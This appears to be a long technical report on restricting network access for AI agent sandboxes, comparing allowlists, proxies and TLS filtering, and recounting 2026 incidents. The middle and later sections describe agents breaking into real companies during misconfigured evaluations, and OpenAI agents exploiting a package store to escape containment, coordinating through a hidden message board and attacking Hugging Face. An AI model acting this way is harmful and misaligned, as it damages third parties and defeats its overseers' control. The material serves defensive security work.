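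The default rule makes a large difference when names are encrypted. A denylist that includes the neighbour would still let the hidden connection through, because the outer name isn't on the list. An allowlist blocks the connection until somebody makes an exception, so encrypted names tend to break some working downloads. An operator who controls the programs in the sandbox may also be able to switch name encryption off.

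### A forward proxy and the design of Claude Code

With a forward proxy, the program in the sandbox sends the proxy the name and port of the website instead of contacting the website itself. The proxy then makes the connection or refuses it. The proxy receives the requested name directly, so it doesn't have to extract the name from a handshake.

Claude Code uses this design for the shell commands that the agent runs, while the agent's built-in web tools follow separate permission rules. According to Anthropic's current documentation, each command has no direct route to the network. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace, which has no connection to the user's network. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

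The command still needs a way to reach the proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. In 2025 Anthropic described this link as a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on one computer. The socket's address is in the file system, so a process can use it without a network connection. On Linux a small program called socat relays the traffic.

If the agent installs beautifulsoup4, the process runs as follows:

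1. Claude Code starts the installer with environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which many programs read to find out where to send their traffic.
2. The installer requests a connection to pypi.org on port 443 from the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the name against the allowed and denied domains.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine or the internal address where cloud providers publish information about a server.
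5. The proxy connects to pypi.org and relays the encrypted traffic, which it does not read.
6. The installer repeats the process for files.pythonhosted.org.

Anthropic added the check on local addresses in version 2.1.284. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to, so anyone who controlled that name's DNS records could point it at the user's own machine.

In this design, the sandbox doesn't need DNS access because the proxy does the lookups. The proxy checks each name against the allowlist first, so an unlisted name never reaches a DNS server. This is stricter than Cilium's example, where the pod can look up any name.

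To apply the PyPI policy, the operator adds "pypi.org:443" and "files.pythonhosted.org:443" to the setting `allowedDomains`. An entry without a port permits every port on that host. The operator also turns on `strictAllowlist`, because Claude Code otherwise lets a user or a classifier decide whether to allow hosts that are not on the list. Claude Code also adds domains from any rule that allows its web-fetching tool to visit a site, so the operator needs to check that no such rule names a domain outside the policy.

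The proxy then blocks the neighbour and allows the upload, as Vercel's filter does. The built-in proxy doesn't decrypt TLS by default. Anthropic warns that broad entries such as github.com can allow exfiltration, and that code in the sandbox may be able to reach unlisted hosts because the proxy relies on a name that the client supplies.

The design breaks programs that don't use the proxy. Plain SSH and most database drivers ignore the environment variables and try to connect directly, so they fail even if the destination host is on the list. Non-TCP traffic also fails, including HTTP/3 and `ping`. Git over SSH works on Linux but not on macOS, where the connection can't authenticate to the proxy.

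When a program uses the proxy to request a host that isn't allowed, it gets a 403 error, and Claude Code names the blocked host in the command's result. If it ignores the proxy, it gets an error such as "Network is unreachable", which an agent can mistake for a broken connection. The agent or user might respond by adding the host to the allowlist, which widens the policy without fixing the problem.

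Anthropic's remedy for an incompatible program is to run it outside the sandbox, with no network proxy or file restrictions. A database driver that needs only one permitted host can then contact any host. An operator with many such programs may be able to restrict access more tightly with a mechanism that redirects connections without needing support from the program.

Other products use a forward proxy to cover more traffic. Docker, which makes software for running containers, sends every outgoing TCP request from its sandboxes, including SSH, through a proxy on the host and blocks other protocols by default.

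### Proxies that decrypt requests

A decrypting proxy can read the whole request. When the installer starts a TLS handshake with pypi.org, the proxy answers in the site's place with its own certificate. The installer accepts the certificate because the operator has configured the sandbox to trust the certificate authority (CA) that issued it. The proxy decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it to PyPI over a second encrypted connection.

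The operator can now describe a download as well as a host:

- allow GET requests to pypi.org for paths that begin with `/simple/`
- allow GET requests to files.pythonhosted.org

The proxy blocks the upload because its method is POST. Among the mechanisms that allow network access, only the proxy restricts the sandbox to downloads, as the policy requires. The others at most restrict it to connections to the two hosts. The proxy still can't determine whether a package is safe, and GET requests can carry some data out because the client chooses the path.

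Decryption and filtering are separate functions, and a product may have only one. Claude Code's built-in proxy has an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, that lets it decrypt traffic so that it can replace placeholder credentials with real ones as requests leave, much as the proxy in the cloud version attaches them. Anthropic states that the setting adds no content filtering. An operator who wants rules about methods and paths has to supply a custom proxy. Claude Code's own domain lists and its check on local addresses don't apply to traffic sent to that proxy, so the custom proxy has to enforce the whole policy, including the default.

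Many programs still work when a proxy decrypts their traffic, but a program that keeps its own list of trusted CAs will reject the proxy's certificate. Anthropic notes that tools written in Go may fail certificate checks in its macOS sandbox. For operators who use a decrypting proxy, its fix is a setting called `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`, which, as the name suggests, weakens network isolation. Changing a request can also invalidate it. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature calculated over their contents, so Claude Code's proxy has to sign them again after swapping in a real key. It can't do this for some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads, so those fail.

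The proxy also becomes a more attractive target because it holds passwords and private data in readable form. Vercel limits this risk by decrypting traffic only for domains whose rules require it. It also gives each sandbox its own certificate authority and discards it when the sandbox stops. According to Tuttle, ordinary permitted connections pass through without decryption. For the PyPI policy, the operator would decrypt traffic to both package hosts and could leave the agent's connection to its AI model encrypted.

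### When rules overlap

A request may match both a permission and a prohibition, so the enforcement point needs a rule of precedence. Suppose an operator replaces the entry for files.pythonhosted.org with a wildcard, and wants to exclude one host under it, here a made-up one:

1. Allow `pypi.org`
2. Allow `*.pythonhosted.org`
3. Deny `old.pythonhosted.org`
4. Deny everything else (the default)

Some filters apply the first rule that matches. Others let any matching denial override every permission.

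| Requested host | Matching rules before the default | If the first match wins | If denial overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| pypi.org | Allow `pypi.org` | Allowed | Allowed |
| files.pythonhosted.org | Allow `*.pythonhosted.org` | Allowed | Allowed |
| old.pythonhosted.org | Allow `*.pythonhosted.org`; deny `old.pythonhosted.org` | Allowed | Blocked |
| pythonhosted.org | None | Blocked | Blocked |
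| example.com | None | Blocked | Blocked |

Under first-match rules, the denial has no effect because the wildcard comes before it. The operator would have to move the denial above the wildcard. When denials override permissions, the order doesn't matter. The enforcement point allows a request only if at least one permission matches it and no specific denial does.

In both Cilium and Claude Code, deny rules override allow rules. In Cilium, a matching `egressDeny` rule blocks traffic even if another rule would allow it. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that `deniedDomains` blocks a domain even when a wildcard in `allowedDomains` would permit it. This is useful when several people contribute rules, because a developer who later adds a wildcard doesn't accidentally reopen a host that the company has blocked centrally.

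The default denial applies only when no permission matches. If it overrode permissions, as a specific denial does, no exception could take effect.

Which rule takes precedence can differ even within one product. When Claude Code's rules about reading files overlap, the one with the narrower path applies, so an operator can block a user's home folder and reopen one project inside it. For network domains, a host on the denied list stays blocked even if another rule allows it.

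Cilium's `*.` wildcard requires exactly one extra part in front of the dot, so the bare name pythonhosted.org matches no entry in the table. Cilium has a separate `**.` form for names with two extra parts, such as a.b.pythonhosted.org.

Two permissions can also interact in a way the operator didn't intend. If one Cilium rule permits all traffic to a host on a given port, and another permits only GET requests to the same host and port, the GET restriction has no effect, according to Cilium's documentation. Traffic only has to match one permission, so adding a narrow permission doesn't limit a broad one. To restrict the traffic, the operator has to remove the broad permission or add a denial.

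### The mechanisms compared

The table applies each mechanism to the PyPI policy. The entry for DNS-based rules follows Cilium's design, the entry for handshake filtering follows Vercel's, and the entry for forward proxies follows Claude Code's. Other products may differ in detail.

| Mechanism | What it can read | How the operator writes the policy | What it can't tell apart | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
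| No network, packages preloaded | Nothing | No exceptions; install packages first | Wanted and unwanted requests | Any package or service the agent needs later |
| Packet filter | IP address, protocol, port | Current addresses of both hosts, port 443 | Sites that share an address; downloads and uploads | Downloads after a host changes address |
| Rules that follow DNS answers | Names in lookups, then IP address and port | Both names, port 443, plus permitted lookups | Sites that share an address; downloads and uploads | Connections made without a lookup; some programs that add a suffix to names |
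| Handshake filter | Site name in the TLS handshake, IP address | Both names | Downloads and uploads; sites behind one encrypted-name provider | Connections with hidden names; traffic without TLS, unless an IP rule permits it |
| Forward proxy | Requested name and port | Both names with port 443, strict mode on | Downloads and uploads | Programs that ignore proxy settings; traffic other than TCP |
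| Decrypting proxy | The whole web request | Both names, GET only, chosen paths | Safe and harmful packages; innocent and leaking GET requests | Programs that reject its certificate; some signed requests, if it changes them |

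## When a declared restriction is not in force

Every mechanism in this comparison works only on traffic that reaches the enforcement point. Complete mediation means that every route out of the sandbox passes through that point. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed the general principle, that a system should check every access, alongside fail-safe defaults.

A sandbox can reach every destination on its allowlist, plus any it can reach by routes that skip the enforcement point. In the earlier hypothetical network, a single unchecked route to every destination would raise the number of harmful destinations open under the allowlist from 2 to 100. A denylist that covered every route would leave only 20 open. The failure is easy to miss because the proxy still refuses unlisted requests from programs that use it.

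A sandbox may leave only one kind of traffic unchecked, such as name lookups. AWS's documentation for AgentCore Code Interpreter, a cloud service that runs code for agents, describes a sandbox mode that restricts network access but still permits name lookups. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past name-lookup filtering and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

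### Stated, configured and enforced restrictions

An operator can state a restriction in the agent's prompt, configure it in a settings file, or enforce it on the network. A restriction in the prompt instructs the agent but doesn't block connections. A restriction in a settings file has no effect until a running component applies it. A restriction enforced on the network makes the connection fail regardless of what the prompt or settings file contains.

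A sandbox can enforce a restriction without declaring it. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a benchmark that runs coding agents under restrictions like those in company networks. Nobody tells the agents about the restrictions, so they encounter them only as ordinary errors, such as a 403 from the proxy. The opposite happened in several evaluations in 2026, where models were told they had no internet access but actually had it.

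### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected without either company knowing. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data.

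One fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had told it that it had internet access, instead of falsely saying it had none.

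In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. This raised the number of affected runs from the six reported in July to seven. Anthropic also revised its July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

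As part of the new analysis, Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts, with the evidence edited. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The evidence a model reads can therefore change its behaviour, but the effect varied between models, and Anthropic measured it only after the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

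Three other developers disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's tests:

- OpenAI reported on 4 August that its models had also been told they had no internet access. In one test, a model exploited a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target.
- Meta said the next day that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote a Meta spokesman who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular.
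- Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's statement that the model stopped after determining that the systems were real.

Meta and Google didn't mention in their published statements what the prompts had told the models about internet access, so only the Anthropic and OpenAI cases clearly show that a stated restriction wasn't enforced. OpenAI's case also shows that one evaluator's error can affect several customers, and Meta's shows how much a developer may depend on a contractor to find such an error. The Google test took place about two months before Anthropic's review, which adds to the evidence that access was open for a long time.

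These four disclosures are not independent evidence. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes them all to the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic's July report describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. On either account, the disclosures are better evidence that one evaluator's controls failed than of how often such failures occur across the industry.

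AISI's exercise in July was a different kind of case, because it had no network restriction to fail.

### What the incidents show about allowlists

None of these accounts mentions an allowlist in the affected environments, so the incidents aren't evidence that an allowlist failed. No developer reran the tests with one in place to find out whether it would have worked.

An enforced allowlist would probably have prevented most of the breaches. The operator of a test with a fictional target has no reason to permit connections to a little-known company's website. It is less clear whether an allowlist would have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing a malicious package on PyPI, because many allowlists for software work include PyPI. But the model first needed an email account to register there, and it got one from a free provider that such a list would probably not include.

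These judgments assume that an allowlist would have been in force, but the same error might have left it unapplied. The public accounts don't identify the faulty setting, and it isn't clear whether a blocking rule was missing or traffic bypassed an existing one.

The incidents suggest that breaches are hard to detect. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them. Irregular says its logs are full of simulated attacks, which makes a real one hard to pick out. It also says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, even a perfect review of 1,000 runs would find no incident about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

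The open connection was much easier to detect than the attacks. If an environment is open by mistake, a test connection to an outside server succeeds whether or not the model ever uses the internet. Anthropic lists checking every internet path before the tests as one of the measures that could have helped.

Irregular now plans to review its evaluations before each run, partly because someone may register a domain matching a fictional name after the test's designers have checked it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

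### Failing open and failing closed

A correctly configured sandbox can also fail to start. The agent's commands then run without the restrictions if the sandbox fails open, or don't run at all if it fails closed.

As of mid-2026, Claude Code failed open by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, if required software is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. On Linux, the sandbox needs two packages, bubblewrap and socat, which the user may have to install. It doesn't support native Windows. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox is unavailable.

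If a command fails after the sandbox has started, Claude Code may by default retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission rules and the user's approval. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` removes that option. Commands listed under `excludedCommands` still run outside the sandbox, and a developer can add to that list even if the company manages the other settings centrally. A company that needs the restriction to hold for every command therefore needs a control outside Claude Code.

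GitLab, which hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, uses Anthropic's sandbox software for some of its agents. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the default as "graceful fallback". If the sandbox is missing or can't start, the job runs anyway, with a warning in its log. The administrator's list of up to 500 allowed domains then has no effect, and the agent can reach anything that the machine running the job can reach.

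GitLab has added an option to require the sandbox, which makes a job fail rather than run without it. Individual projects can't turn this requirement off. However, GitLab enforces it by looking for a command called `srt`, and a project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab therefore warns that the requirement can't guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab suggests a firewall on the host machine or a Kubernetes network policy, either of which could also protect jobs whose `srt` command is not the real one.

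Failing open is easier to defend when a developer is at the keyboard to read the warning and decide whether to continue. In an automated job, the warning may go unread in a log until something has gone wrong. Failing open also suits people who see the sandbox as an extra precaution and would rather work without it than not work at all.

For an unattended agent, failing closed at start-up is usually the better choice. An agent that hasn't started can't leave a task half finished, so refusing to start it only delays the task. The exception is an urgent task, such as restoring a service that has gone down.

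The enforcement point can also break during a run, and the result depends on how the operator built the sandbox. In Claude Code's Linux design, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through the proxy, so it should lose network access if the proxy crashes. If a machine has a direct route to the internet and relies on a firewall rule to block it, losing the rule opens the route.

### Testing a policy before the agent starts

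Boundary-Bench, by Davidovich and colleagues, sends network traffic through a proxy with a fixed allowlist, and a firewall rule rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that doesn't go through the proxy. Before the agent starts, Boundary-Bench tests its restrictions in every sandbox with three kinds of probe, small test operations with a known correct result. Direct probes attempt something forbidden and confirm that it fails. Adversarial probes attempt the same thing by other routes, such as a different port or a child process. Enablement probes confirm that permitted operations still work.

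If a required probe gives the wrong result, the benchmark discards the sandbox and creates a new one. It records the problem as an infrastructure error, so it never counts against the agent. The run also stops if a restriction can't be applied.

The table applies this method to the PyPI policy, assuming a sandbox that uses a forward proxy and doesn't need to look up names itself.

| Probe | Kind | Correct result | Likely meaning of a wrong result |
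|---|---|---|---|
| Request an unlisted site through the proxy | Direct | Refused | The proxy does not deny by default |
| Contact an outside test server without the proxy | Adversarial | Nothing arrives | A route skips the enforcement point |
| Repeat from a child process and on another port | Adversarial | Nothing arrives | The rule covers only some traffic |
| Look up an unlisted name from inside the sandbox | Adversarial | No query leaves | Name lookups are an unchecked route |
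| Download beautifulsoup4 through the proxy | Enablement | The file arrives | The policy blocks needed work |

A sandbox can pass one kind of probe and fail another. If the proxy refuses unlisted sites but a direct route is open, the direct probe passes and only an adversarial probe detects the fault. If the network is down altogether, every denial probe passes and only the enablement probe fails.

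Details of the set-up can also produce a false pass. A connection to a server that is switched off fails under any policy, so the operator should first confirm from outside the sandbox that the test server answers. The operator should also check what arrived at that server, because data can leave a sandbox even if the reply never gets back. The probes have to run under the agent's user account. In Boundary-Bench, the firewall rule applies only to that account, so a probe run by an administrator would test different restrictions.

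Probes, like denylists, cover only the routes somebody thought of. A design with fewer routes leaves less to test. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scheme that scores the strength of enforcement from 0 to 4. Proxy settings that a program can ignore score 1, and structural limits, such as a sandbox with no network device, score 4. The scheme includes scores for 26 products and a probe for checking them, but nearly all the scores are based on documentation, which shows how a product should behave, not what a particular installation enforces.

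Passing a probe also shows only that the restriction was working at the time of the test. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to change a setting or for a component to fail. Operators of long runs therefore have reason to repeat the probes and stop the agent if one fails. An unexpected connection is also a reason to stop the agent. OpenAI found that an internal team had seen instances of disallowed internet access in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but no one had yet understood what they meant for containment.

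## What an allowed destination makes possible

If no route out of a sandbox skips the enforcement point and the proxy refuses every unlisted name, the agent can connect only to destinations the operator approved. That traffic is safe only if the party at the other end is the one the operator had in mind, data moves in the direction the operator expected, and the allowed service doesn't give the agent a way to reach other destinations.

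### Many customers behind one name

A company keeps its test data with a cloud storage provider and adds the provider's domain to the allowlist. Thousands of other customers may keep files under the same domain. Often only the path or account distinguishes one customer's files from another's, and of the mechanisms compared earlier, only a decrypting proxy can read either. An agent that can fetch the company's test data can therefore also fetch a file that a stranger put there, or save the company's source code to a stranger's account.

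Filtering by domain name can separate unrelated sites that share an IP address, but it can't separate customers of a service who share the same domain name. For example, an allowlist entry for the code host github.com covers the project the agent is working on and every other public project on the site, including any that an attacker has just created.

Keeping the company's credentials outside the sandbox protects the company's account, but someone who wants the data can still give the agent a different account to send it to.

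### Services that also accept files

Operators usually list a destination because the agent needs to download something from it, but many of these services also accept uploads. PyPI takes new packages from registered users, and a code host takes commits, bug reports and comments.

A writable service can also connect sandboxes to each other. Suppose an operator gives each agent its own sandbox, with no route between the sandboxes, but lets all the agents use one package store. If the agents can write to the store and read what others have written, they can exchange messages. With n sandboxes, one shared store connects all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

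OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for downloading packages from an internal store. On 12 May 2026, an agent that was missing a file for its task left a note in the store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI, this required no security flaw, because the agents used the credential they already had.

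### Permission and authority

An allowed service may also contact other computers on a caller's behalf. A website that translates web pages, for example, has to fetch each page first. A code host that runs a project's automated tests executes the project's code on its own machines, so an agent that can change the tests can run commands there, with whatever network access those machines have. The sandbox's enforcement point handles only the connection to the allowed service, not the connections that service then makes.

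*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions cover what it can do to things it can access directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file although he has no permission. His authority depends partly on who may contact whom and partly on how Alice behaves.

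An allowlist gives a sandbox permission to contact the listed services. The sandbox's authority, meaning everything it can reach directly or through those services, can be wider. If every service works as designed, this authority also includes the destinations that the services contact for their callers. If the agent can take control of the services, it also includes every destination that the services' own networks let them contact, plus anything the agent can reach from there in turn.

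An operator might run a package proxy, a server that fetches packages from public registries when a sandbox requests them, and make it the only entry on the allowlist. In the earlier hypothetical network of 1,000 outside destinations, the proxy would serve packages from two registries.

| Situation | Outside destinations the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| Direct connections only | 0 |
| The proxy works as designed | 2, for package downloads |
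| The agent controls the proxy, which has open internet access | 1,000 |
| The agent controls the proxy, which can contact only the two registries | 2 |

The second row holds only while the proxy behaves as intended. The last two rows give the worst case for its behavior. Miller and Shapiro considered worst-case analysis too pessimistic as a general method because it ignores programs whose purpose is to limit access. A package proxy is such a program, and relying on it is reasonable if the agent can't subvert it. If the agent is good at finding flaws in software, the worst-case figure is safer to plan with.

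Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles also include least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs. Miller and Shapiro point out that it's unclear whether this means least permission or least authority. In a sandbox, a list with one entry grants very little permission, but in the third row it gives the agent authority over the whole network.

### The package store in the Hugging Face incident

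The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began at a package store of this kind. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working attacks on flawed software, and had switched off its usual filters against dangerous cyber activity. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own network so that agents wouldn't have to contact public registries.

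On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet. The agents instead got out through Artifactory by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it.

Agents first reached the internet through the store on 26 May. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the store, and took it offline. It rebuilt the store, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

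*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review that METR published in August, estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board in the store between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but the shared store connected about 719,000 pairs of agents.

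The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of the damage comes from the two companies involved.

According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the attacker, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications.

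In the same incident, from 9 to 13 July, the agents kept data and attack code on a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They used a credential that was already public to access one customer's account. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the platform beyond the use of that account. Because customers shared the platform's domain, a filter that checked only the domain name could not have distinguished the agents' traffic from any other customer's.

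Blocking the internet may have led agents to probe the service that remained open more than they otherwise would have. In May, an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on Google Drive links that its sandbox blocked tried to reach them through Artifactory. In OpenAI's internal runs of ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An operator whose allowlist makes a task impossible should expect some agents to probe the allowed services.

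Most coding agents would probably not go as far. The model that did most of the work was a research prototype trained to be highly persistent. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of their original rate when the company used the software and standing instructions from Codex, its coding product. However, that reduction depends on the model's behavior, and a network restriction is supposed to work however the model behaves.

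### Evidence from website allowlists

One incident can't show how often allowed destinations are unsafe, but a large study has measured this for a different kind of domain allowlist, used in web browsers. A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), which may list the domains allowed to supply scripts, the programs that run inside a page. CSP is mainly meant to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own script to run in someone else's page.

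Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages. They found Content Security Policies on about 1.68 million hosts, with 26,011 distinct policies among them. Using automated checks, they found that 94.72% of the distinct policies gave no protection against cross-site scripting.

Much of that figure has little to do with allowlists, because about 84% of the policies permitted scripts written directly into the page, which lets an attacker ignore the list of domains. The 2,437 strict policies, which had neither this setting nor a wildcard that allowed every domain, are a better test of the lists. Of these, 51.05% still failed the checks. Some failed because they lacked a rule about browser plug-ins, but 41.65% of the strict policies listed at least one unsafe domain.

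A domain counted as unsafe if it hosted a feature that let an attacker run code of their choice in a page that trusted the domain. Of the 15 domains that websites listed most often for scripts, 14 had such a feature. Most of these features were not faults. They posed no direct risk to the sites hosting them, so the owners had no reason to remove them.

Longer lists were less secure. The median policy listed 12 domains, and the researchers could defeat 94.8% of policies of that length, though they describe very short lists as "still quite safe". The risk grows with length because one unsafe domain is enough to defeat a policy. If each domain had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, a list of 12 would contain at least one unsafe domain about 46% of the time, and a list of 71, the length of Codex's preset, about 97% of the time.

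Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that keeping a secure allowlist for a complex application is not feasible in practice. They proposed that a site instead mark each script it intends to run with a nonce, an unguessable value used only once. The browser runs a script only if its nonce matches the one in the policy. A new setting, `strict-dynamic`, lets an approved script load other scripts. The site then approves particular scripts, wherever they come from, rather than whole domains.

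The percentages don't carry over to AI sandboxes. A CSP protects a trusted page from scripts that outsiders try to inject, while the program in a sandbox may be hostile, and the main worry is often the data it sends out. One unsafe domain in a CSP can remove all of a website's protection against injected scripts, but a sandbox with one unsafe entry still blocks direct connections to everywhere else.

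The replacement doesn't transfer easily either. A nonce works because the attacker doesn't know it, but hostile code inside a sandbox could attach any value the agent holds to a harmful request. For downloads, the hash that PyPI supplies does a similar job by identifying a particular file, but it doesn't limit what data leaves the sandbox. Tran and colleagues would require explicit permission for each destination, and they suggest that it also specify the type of outgoing data and the purpose, but they leave open how detailed the permission should be.

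The reason the lists failed does carry over to sandboxes. Popular domains do many things, and their owners set them up for their own users, not for the people who put them on allowlists. Each added entry brings in more features that whoever wrote the list hasn't examined. *Complex Security Policy*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, traced the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains through the Internet Archive and also found that lists that looked secure could fail because an entry contained a typing error or an expired domain. The same mistake in a sandbox's allowlist would open a route to whoever registered the name.

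### Hardening the services that stay on the list

An allowlist is still useful even though a single well-connected entry can lead to the whole internet. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws in one service before they could get out, while the agents in AISI's exercise had open internet access and needed no flaw. An operator can also examine, rebuild or switch off one service, which nobody could do for the 920 destinations that the denylist in the earlier example left open. After the intrusion, OpenAI blocked its research sandboxes from using Artifactory and later removed it from that environment.

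An allowlist therefore still reduces the operator's work. The harmful destinations it leaves open, A ∩ H, are few enough to check one by one, provided that the operator counts a service as harmful when the destinations reachable through it make it harmful.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends four measures for a package proxy:

- Close the functions that a program downloading packages never uses, such as administration and configuration.
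- Limit the proxy's own outbound connections to the registries it serves.
- Monitor it. Normal traffic consists of short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, so a long connection, a large outflow of data or a run of requests for missing packages stands out.
- Treat the proxy as exposed to the internet if untrusted code can contact it.

GitLab doesn't report a test of these measures, but the incident gives some idea of what each can do. In early July, OpenAI closed vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make, but the agents found another flaw. Closing functions works only if the operator closes the right ones.

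An operator can limit the proxy's outbound connections without knowing where the flaws are. In the table above, this limit reduces the number of reachable destinations from 1,000 to 2. A separate firewall should enforce it, because an agent with administrator control of the proxy could change its settings. OpenAI now says it is using independent firewall controls and preventing compromised services from altering their own network boundaries. The agent can still reach the two registries, which may accept uploads. To remove that route as well, the operator can use a mirror, a copy of the packages made in advance, with no outside connection. The agent can then install only what the operator has copied.

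Monitoring produced a useful warning in this case, but OpenAI didn't act on it in time. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Alerts on a package proxy are little use unless the operator has also decided which ones require stopping the agents.

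Treating the proxy as exposed to the internet might have changed how OpenAI handled access, even though it would not have fixed flaws that nobody knew about. An operator would be unlikely to give every internet visitor the same credential, especially one that let them leave files for each other.

These measures work best for a service that the operator runs. An operator who allows github.com or a cloud storage domain can't disable the service's unused functions, restrict its connections or read its full logs. The operator's main choices are to replace the service with an internal copy or to narrow the allowlist entry.

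## How narrow an allowlist entry should be

An operator who can't replace an allowed service can still narrow the entry that permits it. The plain entry "github.com" limits only the destination. A narrower entry can also limit the caller, the action, the identity and the time. For example, it might let a single program download from github.com, with the company's own account, while the operator is setting up the sandbox. The operator also chooses whether the entry applies to every task or only to one.

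Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, describe two ways an agent under test can misuse its network access. It can contact a destination the task doesn't need, or use a permitted service for something the task doesn't need. Specifying the destination more exactly doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted service. Preventing that requires narrowing the entry in one of the other dimensions. None of the test frameworks they compare, including their own, fully prevents both kinds of misuse.

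| Dimension | Example of a limit | Harm it can remove | What the enforcement point must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | One host instead of a whole domain | Contact with other hosts in the domain | The host name | Downloads fail when a service adds a host |
| Action | GET only, on chosen paths | Ordinary uploads and changes | The decrypted request | Certificates, broken programs, more rules |
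| Caller | Only git may contact the code host | Use of the entry by other programs | Which program opened the connection | Entries fail when programs move |
| Identity | One account and one branch | Changes elsewhere in the service | The credential, and often the request's contents | A proxy that understands the service |
| Time | Open for setup, then closed | Anything the agent would send after setup | The current phase | The agent can't fetch anything later |
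| Scope | A separate list for each task | Contact with hosts that only other tasks need | Which task the sandbox is running | Somebody has to work out each list |

### Destination

The same wildcard can mean different things in different products. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the proxy in the local version of Codex matches `*.example.com` to every subdomain but not example.com itself, and `**.example.com` to both. Cilium uses `**.` for names with extra parts in front of the domain. An operator who copies a list from one product to another may allow or block hosts without noticing.

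NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, will not load an entry as broad as `*.com`. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* recommends exact hosts for programs that connect without OpenShell's web proxy, because a wildcard also permits lookups of every matching name, and those lookups can carry data out of the sandbox.

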